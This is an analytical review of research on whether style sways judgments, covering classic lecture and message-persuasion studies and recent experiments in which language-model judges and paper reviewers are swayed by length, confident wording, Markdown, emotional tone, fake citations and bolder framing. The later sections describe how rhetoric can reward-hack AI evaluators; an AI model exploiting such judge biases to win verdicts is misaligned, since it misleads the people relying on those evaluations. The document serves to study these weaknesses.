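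The effect also depends on what the experimenter asks and how much the students care. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware (1981) reanalysed two of the experiments and split the rating forms into five factors, such as the instructor's enthusiasm and knowledge. In the condition whose incentives were most like those of a real class, expressive delivery raised only the ratings for enthusiasm, and content coverage affected the ratings for knowledge. An overall score would have mixed these two judgments and made the students' accurate description of the lecturer's enthusiasm look like a bias.

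*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* tested several other explanations for the original result, including the speaker's supposed prestige, the audience's ignorance of the subject and a tendency to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. The high ratings appeared again in every sample, but when asked directly what they had learned, the students did not claim to have learned much from the entertaining lecture.

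Most of these experiments used very few lecturers and topics. For example, Naumann, in *The effects of teacher expressiveness*, recorded eight videotapes of one instructor, who varied her expressiveness, her attractiveness and how much she said about herself but kept the lecture content the same. Two hundred students, 25 per tape, rated the expressive lectures significantly higher. The result is good evidence about that instructor giving that lecture, but showing the tapes to more students would not establish whether it holds for lecturers in general.

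### Why one pair of messages is not enough

Jackson and Jacobs made this objection to the whole field in *Generalizing about Messages* (1983). Researchers would compare one confident message with one hesitant message and draw a conclusion about confidence, but their statistics treated only the people as a sample. The messages are a sample too, and one pair can't show how much the effect varies between pairs. The confident version of the bridge argument may do well because "plain and simple" happens to suit a dispute about a bridge.

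The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose an experimenter uses J arguments, each in two versions, and shows each version to n readers. Let σ be the standard deviation of readers' ratings, and let s be the standard deviation of the true effect of confidence across arguments. If different people read each version, the standard error of the estimated average effect is

√( s²/J + 2σ²/(J × n) )

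Recruiting more readers shrinks the second term, which comes from differences between readers, but only using more arguments shrinks the first. For example, σ might be 2 points, s 0.4 points and the budget 2,000 readers.

| Design | Part due to arguments | Part due to readers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 argument, 1,000 readers per version | 0.160 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| 20 arguments, 50 readers per version | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.13 |

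With one argument, the usual analysis would leave out the variation between arguments and report a standard error of 0.09, less than a quarter of the true uncertainty about arguments in general. Spreading the same readers over 20 arguments gives a much better general estimate, even though each argument gets only 100 readers. Experiments can use many arguments if the texts are quite short. Younis and colleagues, for instance, used 32 different statements in their study of restatements.

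In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2024), Blumenau and Lauderdale compared many kinds of rhetoric, including metaphors, personal attacks, moral appeals and appeals to expertise, in arguments for and against policies on a range of British political issues. On average, the kinds differed modestly in persuasiveness, but arguments of the same kind varied greatly in persuasiveness from issue to issue. An experiment on a single issue could therefore easily have misidentified the most persuasive kind.

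Their design solves the problem of too few messages but creates another, because they wrote each argument afresh instead of rewriting a common original. An appeal to expertise has to mention what some expert thinks, and a moral appeal has to give a moral reason, so the arguments differ in content as well as rhetoric. Averaging over many issues reduces the influence of any one reason that happens to be persuasive, but it can't remove a difference that always accompanies a kind of rhetoric, such as the mention of an expert in every appeal to expertise.

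### Average effects and prediction intervals

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on how much such choices matter. It reanalyses 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice a persuader faces, such as whether to use humour. Together they cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The outcomes were beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which are closer to persuasion than the ratings of witnesses and lecturers are.

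O'Keefe and Hoeken express each effect as a correlation, r, between the version people received and how much it persuaded them. The median of the 30 averages was 0.10, which corresponds to a standardized difference of 0.2, or the equivalent of three IQ points. This effect size doesn't measure whether the messages worked, since two messages that both persuade nearly everyone would also have an effect size near zero.

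The average is only part of the result, because the effect of the same choice varies between studies. A confidence interval and a prediction interval describe different things here:

- A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect.
- A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study will probably fall.

In the usual calculation, with m for the average, SE for its standard error and T for the standard deviation of the true effects between studies, the intervals are

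- confidence interval: m ± 1.96 × SE
- prediction interval: m ± t × √(T² + SE²)

where t is slightly more than 1.96 and depends on the number of studies.

Across 34 studies, messages that told a story were more persuasive than messages that did not, with an average r of 0.067. The confidence interval is 0.028 to 0.105, so the average advantage is probably real. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new studies, is −0.107 to 0.237. Together, the intervals imply that the standard deviation of the true effects (T) is about 0.08. If those effects follow a bell curve, the story would be less persuasive in about one new study in five. Thousands more studies would shrink the confidence interval almost to a point, but the prediction interval would still be about −0.09 to 0.22 because the effects themselves differ.

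The table gives some of O'Keefe and Hoeken's results. The last two rows concern changes of content.

| Change to the message | Studies | Average r | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intense language | 15 | 0.018 | −0.043 to 0.079 | −0.195 to 0.230 |
| Rhetorical questions instead of statements | 18 | 0.059 | 0.001 to 0.116 | −0.103 to 0.218 |
| Faster speech | 44 | 0.067 | −0.009 to 0.143 | −0.387 to 0.495 |
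| Metaphor | 91 | 0.070 | 0.047 to 0.094 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
| Humour | 58 | 0.119 | 0.060 to 0.178 | −0.300 to 0.500 |
| Vivid instead of pallid wording | 37 | 0.150 | 0.090 to 0.210 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Stronger arguments | 13 | 0.190 | 0.109 to 0.268 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.182 to 0.268 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The two changes of content have larger average effects than any of the changes of style in the table. Only two of the 30 choices have prediction intervals that exclude zero: adding evidence, and a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener and then restates the offer. The division between style and content is rough, though. A vivid message can easily contain details that the pallid one lacks, and the meta-analyses included studies without requiring proof that the two versions made the same argument.

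O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying the audience or the kind of message did little to make the effects larger or steadier. They tested conditions that had at least ten studies each. Even under the most favourable condition for each choice, the average r typically rose by only 0.06. With two conditions at once it rose by 0.07, and nearly all the prediction intervals still included zero. Only half of the 30 choices had enough studies for the single-condition test, and the researchers acknowledge that subtler conditions might work better.

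Small effects also make individual studies unreliable. Detecting an r of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 780 participants, but the median study in the collection had 161. A study of that size would detect such an effect only about a quarter of the time. The observed r would have to be at least 0.155 to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true effect by at least half. If journals published significant results more readily than others, the averages in the table are too high as well. O'Keefe and Hoeken raise the same possibility.

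These effects are smaller than those in the courtroom study, where style moved ratings by more than a point on an eleven-point scale, probably partly because people form impressions of a speaker more readily than they change their minds. The courtroom study also changed five features at once, some of them dozens of times, and changed how much the witness claimed. With an average of 24 listeners per tape, chance may also have inflated the effect.

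For debate, the width of the prediction interval may matter more than the average. A writer who must choose a style without testing it can expect to gain little, but a debater who can try several styles on similar judges would gain more by keeping whichever works for the argument at hand. Training against a judge is a search of this kind. The meta-analyses did not study such a search, so they can't show how large the gain would be, but it could still be useful even if the average effect is close to zero.

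### Edited papers and longer explanations

In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) tested whether the writing in a paper affects how experts judge it. They had editors improve the language of papers by doctoral students in economics. Thirty economists each judged five papers in their original version and five others in their edited version. The economists rated the edited papers higher in quality, were more likely to accept them for a conference and thought they had a better chance of publication in a good journal.

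This design avoids the weakness of a single pair because it uses many papers and every economist reads some edited and some unedited ones. But editing is meant to make papers clearer, so the economists may have understood the research better in the edited versions. The experiment shows that writing affects experts' judgments, but calling the effect a bias would require evidence that editing helped weak papers as much as strong ones.

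Researchers can check whether the confidence readers gain from a language model's explanation is justified, because the model's answer is either right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

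The extra text may have included new reasons as well as padding, but either way readers gained confidence that the answers did not deserve.

By contrast, when the researchers matched the confidence stated in the explanations to the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A judge trained to ignore every expression of doubt would lose that benefit, though a debater trying to win has little reason to report doubt honestly.

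### News articles rewritten by language models

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite an article about disaster response and changes at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The four versions combined a neutral or emotionally extreme tone with balanced or one-sided coverage. Each version went to 45 American readers, and another 45 read the original. The readers rated how trustworthy and biased the article seemed, how much they agreed with it and how it made them feel.

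The study has more checks than most. Because models tend to favour their own writing, two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether each rewrite had the intended tone and coverage. Three political scientists then rated the rewrites of three candidate articles on seven-point scales, and the researchers chose the article whose rewrites scored best overall. Those rewrites averaged 6.75 for faithfulness to the original.

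That score does not show that the versions have the same content. The rating form asked whether a rewrite preserved the core facts "aside from intended framing or tone shifts", and those shifts include changes of content. Under its instructions, the model had to leave out opposing views in the one-sided version and include at least two distinct perspectives in the neutral, balanced version. A reader who finds the one-sided article less balanced has therefore noticed that opposing views are missing.

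Tone is the better candidate for a pure change of style, but changing it also changed other things. The researchers did not tell the models how to make an article emotional. They noticed afterwards that the extreme versions tended to keep or amplify direct quotations and to add moral judgments and personal accounts of harm, while the neutral versions used fewer quotations. These changes affected content as well as style, because quotations are evidence and "irresponsible" is an accusation. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* argues that researchers should define a difference between messages by features of the text rather than by the state it produces in readers. The courtroom researchers could do this because hedges can be counted. "Extreme sentiment" covers so many features that it would be hard to trace a result to any one of them.

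It is also unclear how strongly the coverage varied. A program labelled each sentence as for, neutral or against, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of sentences with label i. An article with only one kind of sentence scores 0, and an even three-way split scores about 1.58. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions 1.30 and 1.22. The order is right, but the one-sided articles are much closer to an even mixture than to a single view. Either the program missed the slant or the slant was mild. The human raters also gave the chosen article the lowest marks of the three for how clearly its framing had changed, 5.50 out of 7.

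The paper's abstract and introduction describe the results differently. According to the abstract, the extreme tone made readers feel worse and trust the article less, while coverage had subtler effects. According to the introduction, tone changed little, and coverage had the larger influence on how biased the article seemed. Either pattern is uncertain because of the sample's size and how it was recruited. The researchers planned for a medium-sized effect, a standardized difference of about 0.5. For a difference of 0.2, typical of the choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, comparing 90 readers of each tone would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also recruited readers in batches, and mention a batch of 45 for one condition. If each batch read a single version, differences between the batches could look like effects of style.

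Khatiwada and colleagues defend using one article by saying that several topics would have added noise and made the effects harder to isolate. That is true for effects within a single article, but they chose this one partly because it could take an emotional or a neutral tone without becoming polarizing or factually unstable. Rewriting one of the rejected articles removed an attacker's nationality, which reviewers called misleading. Readers' reactions to the article that survived rewriting best may be a poor guide to their reactions to articles that rewriting damages.

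## Language-model judges of rewritten answers

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of rewritten answers at little cost, so experiments on model judges cover more texts and more kinds of rewriting than experiments on people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. The copy gave no new information, so a judge that preferred the longer answer was rewarding repetition.

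Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated such tests in *Justice or Prejudice?* with a framework called CALM. For most of the twelve biases it covers, a language model edits one of two competing answers, or a program adds a remark to the judge's instructions. The judge compares the two answers before and after the change, and the robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Each judge also compares the unedited pairs twice, and the share of verdicts that agree, called the consistency rate, is the baseline for the robustness rate.

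### Which answer the rewrite changes

A rewrite can reverse a verdict only by raising the judge's rating of the losing answer or lowering its rating of the winning one. GPT-4o kept its verdict in 24.3% of pairs when Ye and colleagues gave the better answer an angry tone, and in 98.7% when they gave the worse answer that tone. The second figure does not show that GPT-4o ignores anger, because a judge that penalizes anger would only lower its rating of an answer that was already losing.

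CALM's length test has the same limitation. Ye and colleagues lengthened only the worse answer, so a judge biased against long answers would look perfectly robust.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrite both answers in each pair. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers that people have ranked. For each of seven features of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens or removes it in the better one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judges the rewritten pair, and the researchers keep it only if the human ranking still holds. Of the 500 pairs for each feature, between 291 and 397 remained.

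Rewriting both answers can reverse verdicts that neither rewrite would reverse alone, as these invented scores show.

| Rewrite | Better answer | Worse answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.0 | Better |
| Feature added to the worse answer | 7.0 | 6.7 | Better |
| Feature removed from the better answer | 6.5 | 6.0 | Better |
| Both | 6.5 | 6.7 | Worse |

Adding the feature to the worse answer tests whether style can make a judge prefer it, while removing the feature from the better answer tests whether the judge still prefers that answer when it is written plainly or clumsily. A debater with a weak case can polish only their own speeches, so the first test is closer to the threat of such a debater winning through style. A rate based on both rewrites may overstate that threat.

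Zhou and colleagues measure the result with the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong / verdicts that were correct at first

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 8 of those verdicts become wrong after the rewrite, the rate is 10%. The table gives the rates, in percent, for five features and seven judges, the last of which is a reward model.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confidence | Emotional tone | References |
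|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 22.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models. Ryu and colleagues' test of typing errors did include a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, whose verdicts moved in no clear direction.

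The sensitivity rate leaves out verdicts that start wrong and become right. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, which also include the order of the answers and claims about what most people prefer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Its sensitivity rate was 10.2%, but its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The changes pulled GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly towards the worse answer. Many of Claude's reversals may instead have come from closely matched answers, where any rewording could change the verdict, but there is no paraphrase control to show how many.

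The filter makes both measures harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rewritten pairs but not the originals, so the remaining rewritten pairs may be easier to judge, which would hide some of the loss in accuracy. The filter also removes every pair in which the added style misled Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts its sensitivity. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 were right on 83.0% and 83.1% of the original pairs, but their sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

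### Length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measures whether judges prefer longer or shorter answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs, each containing a short answer and a padded version of it. The short answers average 64 words and the padded ones 178. The judge can choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie is the expected verdict. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that chooses the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, with 10 ties, scores +0.40.

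A score near zero on these pairs could mean that the judge detected that both answers contain the same information, or that it is bad at detecting what an answer contains. A negative score could mean that the judge penalizes padding, or that it favors short answers even when they leave something out. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the longer answer really is better. In each pair, a program made the shorter answer by cutting a complete one to about 40% of its length, stopping at the end of a sentence.

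| Judge | Score on padded pairs | Score when told to reason step by step | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

The cut answers are most informative about GPT-4o and Claude. Neither favoured the padded text under the basic prompt, yet both nearly always detected when most of an answer was missing, so they were not simply choosing the shorter text. The cut answers are less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that always chose the longer text would get them right too. They are also an easy test, since a judge can detect that 300 words are missing and still fail to detect the loss of one step in an argument.

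The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. With 50 pairs, −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. Chance could explain that difference unless all the other pairs were ties. The preference also disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favoured the longer answer by 20 and 22 verdicts, which chance is unlikely to explain.

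It is less certain that the longer answers contained only padding. The rewriter had to add "detail and elaboration" without new facts, and detail can easily include a new reason. Soumik's human check covered formatting but not length. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewriter produced a text shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length.

In JudgeBiasBench, length has the highest sensitivity rate for five of the seven judges in the table above. But that test shortens the better answer as well as lengthening the worse one, and shortening may remove content. In Xu and colleagues' study, cutting words lowered Llama's scores far more than adding words raised them. Two raters checked 16 of the length pairs in JudgeBiasBench and agreed that the better answer was still better in all of them. The gap in quality may still have shrunk, which would make some changed verdicts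 reasonable. Ye and colleagues did not change the better answer, and their judges kept between 88.4% and 97.7% of their verdicts. Reber and colleagues' work on reward models is another reason for caution, because much of the apparent effect of length there came from comparing texts that differed in other ways.

### Confidence

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether confident wording helps a wrong answer beat a right one or only decides between equally good answers. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, contains 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a correct and a wrong answer, and each answer has a confident and a hedged version, which makes 5,120 items. The hedged versions add phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o mini, sees the question and a reference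 answer, and chooses the more correct of two answers or declares a tie.

| Answers compared | Confident answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Confident but wrong, hedged but correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge nearly always preferred the confident answer when both answers were correct, but almost never preferred a confident wrong answer to a correct one. When both were wrong, it usually declared a tie (middle row), which suggests that it was not just favouring confident wording. More likely, a plain correct answer matches the reference more closely than one that begins with "I think", whereas two wrong answers both fail to match it. Datta and Baitalik also suspect that answers in the reference's format have an advantage on short factual questions.

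When both answers are correct, the judge's preference for the confident one may be justified, because the hedged one makes a weaker claim. By the same reasoning, the judge should prefer the hedged answer when both are wrong. But when it picked a winner between two wrong answers, it chose the confident one about four times as often as the hedged one.

The judge also had an easy task, since it could compare both answers with the reference, which a debate judge can't do. Zhou and colleagues' judges had to assess the answers without a reference, and confident wording sometimes helped the worse answer win. Across all 18 judges, the share of correct verdicts that the rewriting reversed ranged from 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained to judge answers. Those figures don't measure how often confident wording makes a judge choose a less accurate answer, because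 the better answer in each pair was the one people preferred, which need not be the more accurate one. The rewriter also changed both answers, making the better one less confident and the worse one more confident.

A pilot for PolyJudge-Uncertain shows how poor rewriting can create an apparent bias. When GPT-4o mini judged answers to five questions one at a time, it accepted 95% of correct confident answers and only 60% of correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then found that some of the hedged Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and added more questions, the judge accepted 99.84% of correct confident answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. An earlier English benchmark, EMBER, found that model judges penalise hedging even when they score answers one at a time. The new result doesn't refute that finding, because it comes from one judge and one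 kind of question.

### Emotional tone

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the better answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Most of the six judges disfavored the sad, angry and fearful versions. The judges kept between 23.8% and 65.9% of their verdicts for those versions, and between 60.9% and 80.3% for the cheerful ones. When they judged unedited pairs from the same set again, they gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time, so the drop is far too large to be random variation.

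One question asks whether "laughter" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first chose a formal answer over a chatty one. An angry rewrite of the formal answer said the matter was "not rocket science" and ended with "Get it right!" Claude then switched to the chatty answer, explaining that the confrontational tone "might be off-putting to some users". Rudeness is a reason to mark an answer down for helpfulness, but not for correctness.

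The judge also checked the content poorly in this example. Both versions of the formal answer contain the false claim that "laughter" comes after "litter" alphabetically, yet Claude called the answer accurate both times.

These reversals are much more common than those in JudgeBiasBench, where an emotional tone overturned 3.0% to 22.3% of correct verdicts for the judges in the table. The two results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues add the emotion to the worse answer. If judges dislike emotional answers, that rewrite makes the correct choice easier, so a low rate could mean that judges ignore the emotion or that they dislike it. The strength of the rewrite matters too. The gloomy wording that Xu and colleagues tested barely lowered one judge's scores.

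### Formatting

Soumik tested formatting with 50 answers, each in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullets and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer could not affect the average. Scores could range from −1, if the judge always preferred prose, to +1, if it always preferred Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

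The preference for Markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version every time for mathematics and reasoning questions (+1.00). For creative writing, Gemini scored only +0.25 and Claude 0.00, while GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Some of the preference may reflect a real advantage, since headings and steps help readers follow a calculation more than a story.

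To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased. The gap is wide for the Gemini models, but the choices of two people, one of them the researcher, are weak evidence of what people generally prefer, and the two agreed on only 53% of the answers.

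Better prompting only partly reduced the preference for Markdown. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference score from 0.68 to 0.49. A more elaborate prompt, which added a scoring rubric and judged each pair of answers in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on a standard benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%. But Claude's preference score with that prompt was 0.73, so a developer who chose it for its accuracy would have kept the formatting bias.

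In JudgeBiasBench, formatting rewrites were also the ones that most often changed the content. While Zhou and colleagues were preparing training data, the rewriter turned a weak answer to the prompt "I want to argue with you" into a well-organised, informative guide to arguing. The filter caught this rewrite. But when their raters checked 16 formatting pairs from the finished benchmark, they found that the rewrite had changed which answer was better in 2 of them. The sensitivity rates for formatting, such as 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may therefore include some cases where the judge reacted correctly to an improved answer.

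### Added references

Ye and colleagues added invented book citations, quotations and web addresses to answers, following Chen and colleagues, who had tested people as well as models. This tests the effect of false evidence rather than style, and readers need the consistency rate to interpret the results.

| Judge | Same verdict on unedited pairs | Same verdict after a fake book citation | Same verdict after a fake web address |
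|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 85.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo changes 16% of its verdicts when an answer cites a fake book, but it also changes 14% when it judges the same answers again, so the citation may explain little of the change. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacts strongly to the citation even after allowing for its own inconsistency. The comparison is approximate, because the citation test used 150 pairs and the consistency test used 439.

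A judge's explanation may not identify what changed its choice. In one example from Ye and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to an answer about global poverty after the researchers added a fake web address to that answer. They write that the judge cited the fake reference as its reason, but the explanation praises World Bank statistics that were already in the answer before the edit.

In JudgeBiasBench, fake references overturned few correct verdicts, except with weaker judges. They overturned 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The rewriter also weakens or removes references in the better answer, so the judges may have changed some verdicts because that answer lost evidence.

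### Training judges to resist style

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the judges' bias through training. For the features of style, they kept the better answer to each question and had GPT-4o write extra answers that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed one feature, such as a confident tone. They then trained judges to prefer the better answer. Judges that write out their reasoning received a reward for each correct verdict, while reward models were trained to score the better answer above the others. The table shows the results for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. Both reward models in the table were trained by the same method and differ only in their training data.

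| Judge | Training | Sensitivity rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Writes out its reasoning | Ordinary examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Writes out its reasoning | Biased examples added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model | Ordinary examples | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Reward model | Biased examples added | 14.4% | 75.9% | 77.7% |

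Ordinary training explains some of the first judge's improvement, but the added examples roughly halved the remaining sensitivity rate. They also slightly reduced the judge's agreement with the correct answers on all four general benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adding more biased examples did not lower the sensitivity rate further, and mostly made agreement worse.

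The judges may not have learned to ignore style. A judge that ignored it should do about equally well on the original and altered pairs, but the trained judge that writes out its reasoning did 5.3 points better on the altered ones, and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 with the full method did 6.5 points better. The filter may have made the altered pairs easier. But the training also adds the features of style only to wrong answers, so the judges may have learned to treat polish or confidence as a sign of error. Adding the same features to the better answer would test this, because judges that had reversed their bias would mark down correct answers for being well presented. A debater could exploit that bias by making a weak case look plain.

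## Language-model reviewers of rewritten papers and research ideas

Confident wording ought to sway a reviewer of a scientific paper less than a judge of a short answer, who often has nothing to check its claims against. A reviewer who reads that a method is a major advance can check the paper's results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* by rewriting whole papers and giving them to language-model reviewers. Human experts rate professionally edited papers more highly, but editors change many things at once, whereas Li and colleagues asked for one kind of change at a time.

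### Six features in two directions

The researchers took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, with 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. They removed the authors' names, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrite every paper in twelve ways, each pushing one of six features in a "positive" or a "negative" direction. Further rewrites combined the features, which brought the collection to 4,200 manuscripts. Five models then reviewed the manuscripts using two prompts.

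The table shows how much each version's overall score differed from the original's, on a conference scale that runs up to 10. The figures are averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts. The contrast is the positive version's change in score minus the negative version's.

| Feature | Positive version | Negative version | Change, positive | Change, negative | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
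| Evidence framing | Stresses the reported comparisons | Plays down the method's advantage | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty stance | Asserts the claims and their novelty | States them cautiously | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope framing | Frames the findings broadly | Ties them to the settings tested | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Contribution salience | Announces the contributions | Works them into the narrative | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
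| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

The reviewers gave nearly every original a 3, 5, 6 or 8, so an average change of 0.3 points means that most scores did not change and a minority moved by a step or more. The larger contrasts could still affect which papers are accepted. A score of 6 counts as a weak acceptance, and the same papers reached at least that score 13 percentage points more often with positive evidence framing than with negative framing. The difference was 12 percentage points for novelty framing and 9 for scope framing.

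### When both directions raise the score

Making a paper more formal raised its score by 0.142 points, and making it plainer raised it by 0.034. As with the warm and cold rewrites of the bridge argument, gains in both directions suggest that something the two rewrites share, such as tidier prose, raises the score. If the rewrites shifted the register by equal amounts in opposite directions, the shared effect is 0.088 points, and the change in register adds 0.054 points for the formal version and subtracts 0.054 for the plainer one. The same calculation gives a shared effect of 0.12 points for contribution salience.

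These estimates are rough. Under the standard prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the plainer version's change runs from −0.03 to 0.10, so that version may not have gained. Rewriting also didn't help in general, since the average change across all twelve versions was only +0.003 points with the standard prompt and +0.020 with the strict one. For novelty and scope, the two changes average about −0.08, perhaps because authors already present their work as novel and broad, which leaves a rewriter more room to weaken those claims than to strengthen them.

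The shared effect also depends on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the average rewrite about 0.2 points below the original. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and the standard prompt, Sonnet's score fell by 0.31 points when the rewrite stressed the evidence and by 0.44 when it played the evidence down. The 0.13-point difference suggests that Sonnet scores a paper slightly higher when the evidence is stressed than when it is played down, but lowers its score for both rewrites. Taken alone, the 0.31-point drop would look like a penalty for stressing evidence. None of the twelve versions is a neutral paraphrase, which would have directly measured the drop due to rewriting itself.

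### Whether the science stayed the same

Li and colleagues describe the scientific content as preserved, but the rewriters could change captions, tables, the order of the text, and how results were presented and interpreted. The instructions required them to keep the methods, reported values and findings, but not the exact meaning of each sentence.

A program then compared each rewrite's citation keys, labels, links, image files, equations, code and bibliography with those of the original. This check would catch a deleted citation or an altered equation, but not a wrong number in a sentence, a missing "may" or an omitted limitation. The researchers inspected the anonymised originals by hand to confirm that removing the authors' identities had changed nothing else. For the rewrites, their claim that the content stayed the same rests on the instructions and the structural checks, neither of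 which can establish that two versions make the same argument.

Even a rewriter that followed the instructions perfectly would change the argument for three of the features. "The method improves accuracy" is a different claim from "the method improves accuracy on the three datasets we tested", and an assertive statement of a finding is a different claim from a cautious one. Playing down a method's advantage can remove a comparison that the authors used as a reason. These three features have contrasts of 0.43 to 0.59. The features closer to pure style have contrasts of 0.01 to 0.14, and the smallest is for vocabulary and syntax, the purest of them. On this reading, model reviewers respond to how much a paper claims and barely respond to how elaborately it is worded.

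That response can still be a mistake. If the rewriter kept the results intact, both versions report the same evidence, and a reviewer rating the findings should score them equally. The reviewers also gave separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. In most combinations of reviewer, rewriter and prompt, the overall score moved with contribution and soundness and only weakly with presentation. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, using the standard prompt on GPT-5.5's rewrites, the correlations were 0.75 for contribution, 0.50 for soundness and 0.28 for presentation. So the rewriting changed the model's assessment of the science. Either the model scored bold framing as merit, or some of the science changed along with the framing. Comparing the claims in both versions of a sample of manuscripts would help to determine which.

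### Telling reviewers to ignore presentation

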